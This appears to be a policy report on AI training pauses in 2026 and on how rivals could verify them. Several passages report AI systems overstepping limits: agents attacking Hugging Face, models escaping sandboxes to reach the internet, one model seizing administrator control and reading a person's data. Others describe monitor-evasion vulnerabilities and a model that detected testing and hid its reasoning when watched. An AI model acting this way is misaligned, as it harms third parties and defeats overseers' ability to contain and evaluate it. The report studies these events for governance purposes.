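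No leading developer agreed to the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim about its plans, not agreeing to pause. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it released in December. Musk started an AI company, xAI, which released a chatbot in November.

Google had openly said that it was training a new model, yet no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter. Anyone judging by releases alone could have concluded that the industry had paused.

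In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks today's models are very different and that an extra year or two of safety research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. Anthropic would judge for itself whether that had happened. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical blog post, describes how the promise weakened. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's rating from "moderate" to "weak". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment to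 pause with regular risk reports, a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and outside expert review in certain cases. It has since begun publishing the risk reports.

Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, that exception could apply most of the time.

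In June 2026, Anthropic offered to pause on a different condition, that its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The blog post dismisses this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. A less cynical reading is that Anthropic was describing a stag hunt. But even if every rival wanted to pause, none could meet the verification condition without allowing some form of inspection.

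### What stopped in 2026, and what continued

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What could continue | Length | What ends it | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Pre-training | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's decision | OpenAI staff |
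| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on weaker models | 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | OpenAI staff |
| Anthropic, summer | Models' access to outside systems during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and some cyber evaluations | Other training | Several weeks | Anthropic's decision | Anthropic staff, perhaps outside evaluators |
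| Anthropic, November to January | None, according to the company | Pre-training of the next model | Smaller research, post-training and releases | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | Anthropic staff, perhaps outside evaluators |
| Anthropic, after each frontier model | Completion of training | Use of the new model to make later models more capable | Safety, alignment and security research | 14 days | Fixed term | Anthropic staff, perhaps outside evaluators |

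OpenAI announced its first halt on 18 August, about a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing the release of its next model, Astra, that month because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Outsiders could confirm the delayed release but not the halt.

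OpenAI's September halt was broader. After a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, the company stopped nearly all work with its most capable models while it improved their containment. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day halt that ended on 1 October must have begun around 20 September.

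During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their isolated computing environments. The agents found software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. These changes gave it a specific reason to restart, but OpenAI itself designed the test, judged the results and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

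OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was 22 days after training resumed, twice the length of the halt. A rival that had stopped in response and waited for OpenAI's announcement would have stayed idle for three weeks while OpenAI trained. A mutual pause therefore needs to require companies to announce its end in advance, as well as its beginning.

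Anthropic's summer halt followed failures to contain its own models. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four models that gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, an early model working on an impossible task found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and accessed a person's data.

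Anthropic then suspended some cyber evaluations before release and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it uses to train models by trial and error. It disclosed this on 31 August. Anthropic decided which environments counted as higher-risk, so an outsider could not tell whether it had stopped half of its reinforcement learning or only a small part.

Starting in April, the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and it blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

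### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

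Anthropic had postponed a run that had not begun, though several headlines described this as a halt to training. A postponement is much harder to confirm than a halt, because no activity stops. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. Outsiders also will not see pre-training begin.

The published dates allow a wide range of delays. If the delay was exactly six weeks and ended in January, the planned start was 20 November or later, and no more than ten days of the delay had passed when Amodei announced it. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, waiting until January would mean a delay of almost nine weeks or more.

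A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether this was a real pause, or whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because developers need time between large runs to study results and prepare data. Pre-training also accounts for a shrinking share of the leading companies' compute, so Anthropic could keep most of its chips busy while pre-training was paused.

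Other readers thought a fake pause was unlikely. One argued that an employee would reveal it, and another that Anthropic would not give up people's trust for such a minor gain unless it thought it was within a few months of superintelligence. That exception matches the earlier detection condition, which fails when a company expects a decisive advantage.

#### Cost and motive

Amodei responds to doubts about the delay's importance by saying that six weeks is very substantial in such a close race. He also maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. His best-known example is Mythos, a model Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

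The delay could be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A late release would reduce revenue in 2027, when the model would otherwise have been on sale. The size of the loss is unknown because faster work later could make the release delay shorter than the pre-training delay.

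Anthropic could have made the announcement without intending to wait, but its other measures are better evidence of intent. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. A company that wanted to train at full speed in secret would need those employees more than one that meant to wait. These figures also come from Anthropic, but reassigning a hundred employees is harder to fake than a date on a private schedule.

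Critics suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and they rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. It also notes that Anthropic's warnings about AI in 2026 kept appearing near product launches or financing events. Anthropic had so many of both that some would have coincided by chance. A commercial motive also wouldn't settle whether Anthropic postponed the run, because a company can profit from a reputation for caution and still have been cautious.

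#### The share prospectus as a check

Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors five weeks earlier, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on 26 October. A company needs this document before it can sell shares to the American public. According to NDTV's report on the filing and Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote in the risk factors that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect against theft of its weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) described the same passage in the prospectus on the first day of trading.

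The accounts are compatible but not identical. In the filing, Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason for a delay of "more than a month". In November, Amodei described a delay of "at least six weeks" and added alignment as a reason. Because Anthropic had told investors about the postponement before November, it could not have noticed late that month that it had no run under way and only then decided to call that a safety delay.

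American securities law gives Anthropic a reason to be accurate. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise sceptical, therefore concludes that Anthropic did move something. But no regulator had confirmed it. On the cover of the filing, Anthropic gave the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not judged the document's accuracy.

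The law also protects investors rather than rivals, so it does less to stop a company from exaggerating its restraint than from exaggerating its progress. If Anthropic had secretly started the run on schedule, it would have finished its next model earlier than investors expected, and they would probably have gained. They would have had a loss to sue over only if the deception came out and the share price fell. A rival that had slowed down in response to the supposed delay would have lost much more, but would have had no claim as an investor.

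California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. A false claim to have delayed a training run for safety might break this rule, but the state would first have to discover that the claim was false, and the law's fines are small.

Legal liability depends on what a company has stated precisely. Anthropic did not disclose the postponed run's original date or size, or a measurable standard for starting it. It could therefore begin training in January with whatever security it then considered adequate, without making any statement in the prospectus false. This check also does not apply to government projects, which have no shareholders.

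### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Researchers may use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. He presented the wait as a first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

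The pause would probably slow development only slightly. If the next model took four months to develop, a complete stop of 14 days would add about 12 percent to that time. The actual delay is smaller because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model and go without only the new model's improvements for those two weeks. The pause may be more useful for giving staff time to study the new model before they rely on it than for slowing development.

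Anthropic must also decide when training is finished, although post-training has no clear end. It must separate capability research from safety research, although a tool for finding a model's errors can serve both. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety, but did not say that anyone would check the 14-day wait or publish a log of the jobs that used the model. Such a log could show a breach more clearly than satellite observation, because the wait changes what researchers do with a model rather than how busy the chips are.

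### What competitors released

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second halt began. OpenAI did not make the halt public until about 25 September, and Anthropic must have trained and tested the model well before then, so the release was probably not an attempt to take advantage of the halt.

On 1 September, OpenAI said it would limit access to Astra's strongest cyber capabilities, while Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models that were less likely to restrict users' requests. Anthropic had disclosed the day before that it had paused some of its own training, and its model updates mainly reflected decisions it had made before OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) therefore also drew a misleading contrast when it presented the two companies as moving in opposite directions.

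In mid-August, an analyst told Axios that if Anthropic did not commit to an internal pause while others slowed down, it would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Anthropic's summer halt may already have begun by then, but the company had not announced it. Developers who cannot tell whether a rival is cheating often cannot tell whether it is holding back either, and may speed up unnecessarily.

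Releases also reveal little about a company's most advanced work. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a stronger model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during its pre-training delay. Those releases did not break its promise, because the delay covered only the next model's pre-training.

To show that a company exploited a rival's pause, an outsider would need evidence that the company changed its plans after learning of the pause, for example by moving chips into a training run or bringing forward a start date. That evidence is in the company's internal records. A company might also gain without changing its plans, by continuing at its usual speed while its rival waited.

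### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. He called this the key step toward making any slowdown promise verifiable. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI later made the same commitment.

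Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors work for a regulator with legal power to demand records and order changes. An AI company admits its evaluators voluntarily and can limit what they see or publish.

The commitment to work with embedded evaluators has gone further in practice than the promises to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing that it would take this step on its own but wanted the rest of its pacing plan to apply across the industry.

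METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

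METR's stay shows that an AI company can admit outsiders and let them publish findings about its internal work. But METR could not have confirmed the pre-training delay, because it left before the planned November start. To confirm the delay, an evaluator would need the schedule from before it and a record of the jobs on every large cluster until January. The evaluator could then publish one sentence saying whether a run had started, which would reveal almost nothing about the model.

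METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. In October they reported finding several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review shows that access is useful, because nobody could have found these problems from outside, but also that a visit is limited if it ends before the company has finished its repairs.

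Mowshowitz argues that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised. He thinks such access is expensive and awkward even for a well-meaning company, because it has intellectual property to protect. The same trade-off between transparency and security keeps inspectors out of military sites, although American companies and evaluators can at least sign legally enforceable confidentiality agreements.

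Trust in the evaluators also depends on who is relying on them. OpenAI might accept METR's word that Anthropic had not started a training run, since METR has worked with both companies. The Chinese government would have less reason to accept the word of an American nonprofit that Anthropic had chosen, and the US government would probably doubt a Chinese evaluator chosen by a Chinese company.

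## Proposals for notifying and pausing large training runs

Most published proposals for slowing AI training assume that somebody can inspect the developers, whether a foreign government, a regulator or an auditor invited by the company. The parts that would still work without inspection mostly concern what companies publish and which machines they can buy. Limits on what happens inside a data centre depend much more on trusting the developer.

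### Proposals for companies

The mildest proposals came out of a 2023 workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues list six: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation of models, marks showing where content came from, joint testing and crisis exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. None of these limits training, so they need no threshold or exit condition, and none requires anyone to enter a data centre. The hotlines and incident sharing resemble the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026. The list omits advance notice of training runs, although documentation published with a finished model could confirm or contradict such a notice.

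*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, proposes a stronger scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a company found, for example, that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would pause certain work on that model, and its competitors would learn of the result and pause related work. The companies would then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Because a failed test triggers the pause, the scheme needs no compute threshold. The paper describes four versions of it.

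| Version | Why developers pause | What survives without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A pause after any failure that the developer chooses to disclose |
| Agreement | A promise to the other developers | The promise, though the others cannot see who has failed a test |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every developer's models | Very little, because the auditor needs access to unreleased models |
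| Legal requirement | The law | The legal duty, but no independent check on it |

The more binding versions also depend the most on access. The legal version poses a further problem for a foreign government, which can read the law but cannot tell whether the regulator enforces it.

American antitrust law is an obstacle to the middle two. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint decision to postpone new products might do that. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A company runs little antitrust risk if it pauses on its own or to obey a law. In September 2026, Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require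 government support", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Notices between companies could also raise suspicion of collusion, since competitors would be telling each other their production plans. Developers would be safer sending notices to their own government, which could pass a shorter version to a rival government.

### Agreements between governments

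MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets the strictest limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what the largest runs used in 2025, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

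The draft requires owners to submit any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to monitoring. Under this report's earlier assumptions, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so clusters below the threshold pose little danger on their own. The hypothetical site with 100,000 chips would need only seven hours. A satellite cannot detect seven hours of training at a site that serves customers all year, so the ban is harder to verify at large, known data centres. Without inspection, the coalition could still trace chip sales and watch for new construction, but it could not check compliance with the training limit unless the large sites shut down.

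The AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on shared customer records and auditors. In that scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, a later post from the same group, suggest that it may be better to start at home. They call their ideas tentative and set out four options:

- Companies stop improving frontier models altogether, for example by spending all their compute on answering outside customers. This is a stopgap until better rules are ready.
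- Companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety work, and publish the code and results of the safety work. Regulators adjust the percentages as they measure capabilities.
- Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- Independent assessors estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month.

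The second option would leave 5 percent of compute for everything else. For a company with 200,000 chips, that would be 10,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 289 days. The example limit in the fourth option is looser than it appears, because a company that stayed just under 1 percent every month would create a risk of about 11 percent over a year.

All four need auditors with extensive access. The publication rule would lose the least without them, since anyone can read published code and judge whether it is safety research. But readers could not tell whether the published work had used 25 percent of the company's chips or 5 percent.

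### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". The idea is to change the chips so that a pause depends less on anyone's restraint. To train a model, a chip must calculate how each of the model's weights should change and then change it. A chip with an approved model's weights built into its circuits can answer questions quickly but cannot practically train a new model.

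*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three researchers in Mint, sets out a plan for a pause. Governments would take a census of existing AI chips, stop production of chips that can train models, and allow production of chips that can only run them. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became plentiful. Scientists could keep some training-capable chips at internationally governed sites for declared research. The pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

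The researchers chose chips because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The statistician William Fithian, a co-author of the paper, told the science magazine Nautilus that China had come closest to a complete domestic supply chain but still needed foreign components. The few supplier countries could therefore refuse to sell the machines without entering any data centres. But they would need access to the chip factories to check which kind of chip they make.

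Existing chips are a bigger gap. Fithian puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and thinks nobody could easily hide work on that scale behind another activity. But the world already has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If a census missed 1 percent of them and one government controlled the missing chips, that government would have about 200,000.

Old chips would wear out during a pause, but better methods would let the remaining ones do more. If a fifth of a hidden stock of chips failed every year while efficiency tripled, the stock's effective computing power would multiply by 2.4 each year. This is a pessimistic case, because researchers would have fewer chips to experiment with during a pause and would probably discover better methods more slowly. A violator could also use inference-only chips to generate training data for a small cluster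 of old chips.

The paper assumes that the US and Chinese governments each want to pause only if they can confirm that the other has paused, and it doesn't claim that the plan would work without verification. The controls on chip-making equipment would remain in place without inspection, but the pause itself would depend largely on trust in the early years, when most chips in use could still train models.

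### A waiting period between models

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His November essay instead proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a frontier model before using it to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's own version of this wait is 14 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

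The rule applies when a company completes a model, so it needs a definition of "frontier" but no compute threshold. If companies took four months to develop each model and stopped completely during the wait, a 60-day wait would lengthen development by about half and a 90-day wait by about three-quarters. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with older models. Lifland and colleagues' nine-month rule would delay companies at least three times as long.

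Outsiders could check almost none of this, because the same chips and researchers would be just as busy during the wait, working on a different model. The wait is one of five parts of Amodei's proposed legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises. The others are risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. Within one country, the embedded evaluators could check the wait from the company's logs, but a rival country would have to trust those evaluators.

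Critics object to the plan from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei gives regulators great power without explaining how to keep them honest, and that large companies would write the rules. Representative Greg Casar wants Congress to ban superintelligent AI permanently and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. A ban would not make it easier for Beijing to check what the American government is doing, and it would make cheating more rewarding.

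### OpenAI's capability thresholds

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on how good models may become, measured partly by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means a model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7.

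In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which is close to the uncertainty of a coin toss, and he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to take these steps:

1. Agree on how to evaluate such models and scrutinise the case for their safety by the time anyone first uses them.
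2. Set a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it.
3. Cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.
4. Set the next limit in the same way.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named neither a first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

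Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, put the idea into two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce the limits.

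A perplexity limit would capture the gains from more efficient training methods, which a compute threshold misses. However, perplexity measures only the pre-trained model. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have permitted all of that progress. Altman and Brockman's "other evaluations" would have to measure the gains from post-training and reasoning.

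Comparing companies is also difficult. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and a model that uses longer tokens has more to predict each time. If two models predicted a passage equally well overall but one divided it into 20 percent fewer tokens, that model might score 1.00 and the other 0.80. Evaluators could correct for this by measuring error per character instead of per token. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and scored 0.819, so a common test is at least possible. A company that had the test data could train on it and appear more advanced than it was. Under a limit, it would instead be tempted to submit an older or deliberately weakened model.

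Without inspection, perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is easier to check for some companies' models than for others. Anyone can measure it when a developer publishes a model's weights, as several Chinese companies do. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' weights secret, and outsiders cannot measure a model that its developer has not released. Chinese compliance could therefore be easier to check than American compliance, at least for models that Chinese companies choose to publish.

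### A sample notice

None of these proposals includes a complete form for announcing a training run. Suppose the American government sends the Chinese government the following notice on 30 January 2027, 30 days before the run starts. Under the earlier assumptions, 200,000 chips would together perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the run in about 72 days.

| Field | Entry | Could the rival confirm it alone? |
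|---|---|---|
| Site | One data centre, with coordinates | Yes, that it exists and looks large enough |
| Power | 270 MW | Roughly |
| Start date | 1 March 2027 | Only if the site was visibly idle before |
| Chips | 200,000 H100-equivalents | Very roughly, from power and sales records |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No, only the most the site could have done |
| Expected end | 12 May 2027 | Only if the site then goes idle |
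| Purpose | A general-purpose commercial model | No |
| Safety tests | Names and dates of planned tests | No, though published results may appear later |

The chip count is uncertain because newer chips do more computation with the same power. At the efficiency that Epoch projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 270 MW could support more than 400,000 H100-equivalents. A rival that knew only the power could therefore underestimate the site's capacity by half.

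Even so, the recipient could catch some false entries by comparing the fields. If the notice gave the same chips and dates but a total of only 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips would be running at 8 percent of full speed instead of the assumed 40 percent, and the recipient would have good reason to ask about the difference. This check would mainly catch mistakes and clumsy lies, because a careful liar would make the numbers agree.

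The last field leaves out test scores because disclosing them could encourage a rival to cut corners on safety, as in the race models described earlier.

#### Late, missing and amended notices

If the notice arrived on 20 March, the run would already be about a quarter complete. China would have lost its warning, but the notice would still be some evidence of American good faith, since a government set on hiding a run would not normally announce it. That evidence would be much weaker if the notice came the day after a newspaper described the site than if it came with an apology before anybody had noticed.

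A missing notice is harder to interpret. As an illustration, suppose satellites show that a large site has become busy, and that 30 percent of such sites are training models while the rest serve customers. If developers announce 90 percent of their training runs, the lack of a notice lowers the chance that this site is training to about 4 percent. If they announce only half, the chance is still about 18 percent. A recipient that trusts the system will therefore take the lack of a notice as a sign that no training is under way, which helps a violator. The monthly message proposed earlier would help the recipient, because a violator would have to state falsely that it had no covered run in progress.

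An agreement could also let the recipient ask what a busy site is doing and require an answer within two days. A government could lie, but the lie would be about a particular building on a particular date, and later evidence could expose it.

Suppose the United States instead amends its notice in April, doubling the planned compute to 10²⁷ FLOP and moving the end date to late July. The developer may have decided to continue because early results were so good, or it may have lost weeks to a technical fault and started again. One amendment would not be enough to tell which happened. A long series of amendments that always increase the total would suggest that the developer deliberately understates its plans. The agreement could require amendments well before the run reaches its original size, so that they cannot be used to excuse broken promises after the fact.

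#### How a notice could start a race

Giving notice of a training run may lead a rival to train sooner. Suppose both countries must give 30 days' notice and China could assemble 300,000 equivalent chips. If China announced an equally large run the day after receiving the American notice, it would start one day after the Americans and finish in 48 days, more than three weeks before them. Without the notice, China might have waited until summer.

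A Chinese developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP might also increase it to match the size of the American run, and American developers would then see from China's notice that the run had grown. Companies could also announce runs they did not intend to carry out, to discourage competitors or keep their options open. Notices should therefore expire if the run does not begin within a few days of its stated date.

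A shorter warning period and a rough size, such as "between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP", would make these responses less likely, but would also make the notice less useful as a warning and harder to check. Pachocki faced a similar choice when he published OpenAI's perplexity scores. He acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood, but judged that shared safety measures were more urgent.

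A rival may discover a huge training run even without a notice. Daley's case for reciprocal warning implies that the rival may then imagine something worse than the actual run and respond with an emergency programme. Notices are therefore most useful for runs that the rival would probably discover anyway. A sender that discloses a well-hidden run gives up a real advantage and may start the race it wanted to avoid.

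### Three ways to design a pause

A pause can last for a fixed term, begin when a model fails a test, or depend on whether the rival has also stopped. Several proposals combine these designs. The hardwired pause, for example, would last about ten years but also depend on both governments taking part.

| | Fixed term | Triggered by a test | Conditional on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins | On an agreed date | When a model fails | When both sides stop |
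| Ends | On an agreed date | When safeguards meet a standard | When either side believes the other has resumed |
| What the rival must know | Whether training has stopped | Also whether the tests were thorough and honest | Whether training has stopped, at every moment |
| Main weakness | Preparation for the restart | Weak or inconclusive tests | False alarms |

#### Fixed terms

A fixed-term pause is the easiest design to check because neither side has to judge a model or a safeguard. Both know when the pause should end, and developers don't have to explain runs that start afterwards. But developers can use the time to prepare. If training efficiency triples every year, it will be about 1.7 times higher after a six-month pause. The 72-day run would then take about 42 days, so the developer would recover one of the six months it had lost. It might recover more by installing extra chips during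 the pause.

A fixed term also ends whether or not anyone has made the technology safer. The parties could agree to renew it, which would reduce the temptation to cheat near the end.

#### Test results

A pause triggered by a test targets the danger better, but it rewards developers who test badly. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each test has a 20 percent chance of revealing it. A company that ran ten independent tests would have an 89 percent chance of finding the ability and having to pause, compared with 36 percent for a company that ran two. Without access to the companies, outsiders could not tell a safe model from one that its developer had hardly tested.

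Some test results will also be unclear. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests of Astra in which the model detected about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

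An agreement therefore has to specify what happens after an inconclusive result. Astra's developer could have continued under a rule that requires developers to stop only when a model fails, but would have had to wait under one that lets them proceed only when a model passes. Altman and Brockman's principle that developers must demonstrate adequate safeguards supports the stricter rule. However, that rule gives a developer more reason to claim success, and a rival country could not examine the evidence.

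Telling competitors about a failed test could also do harm. News that a model can find a new class of software flaws would warn responsible developers, but a military laboratory would also learn from it that such a model is possible. A notice reading only "serious cyber capability found, related training paused" would reveal less than a technical report, but it would still reveal the most important fact, which is that a model can have such a capability.

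#### Conditions on the rival

A conditional pause protects each side from being left behind, and governments are unlikely to accept a long pause without that protection. Anthropic made a conditional offer of this kind in June 2026. The company said that month that a real pause would need companies in several countries to stop at the same time, and that training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026).

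Without verification, this protection makes the pause fragile. Suppose each of two honest governments has a 2 percent chance per month of wrongly concluding that the other has resumed training. If either mistake ends the pause, it has about a 62 percent chance of lasting a year. If consultations cleared up three out of every four false alarms, the chance would rise to about 89 percent. A duty to ask questions and wait two weeks before resuming could preserve a pause between honest parties, but it would also give a violator two more weeks to train before the other side resumed.

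Conditions can also weaken a company's existing safety rules. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Altman and Brockman now complain that they make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. A company without that knowledge can easily mistake a careful rival for a careless one and lower its own standards unnecessarily.

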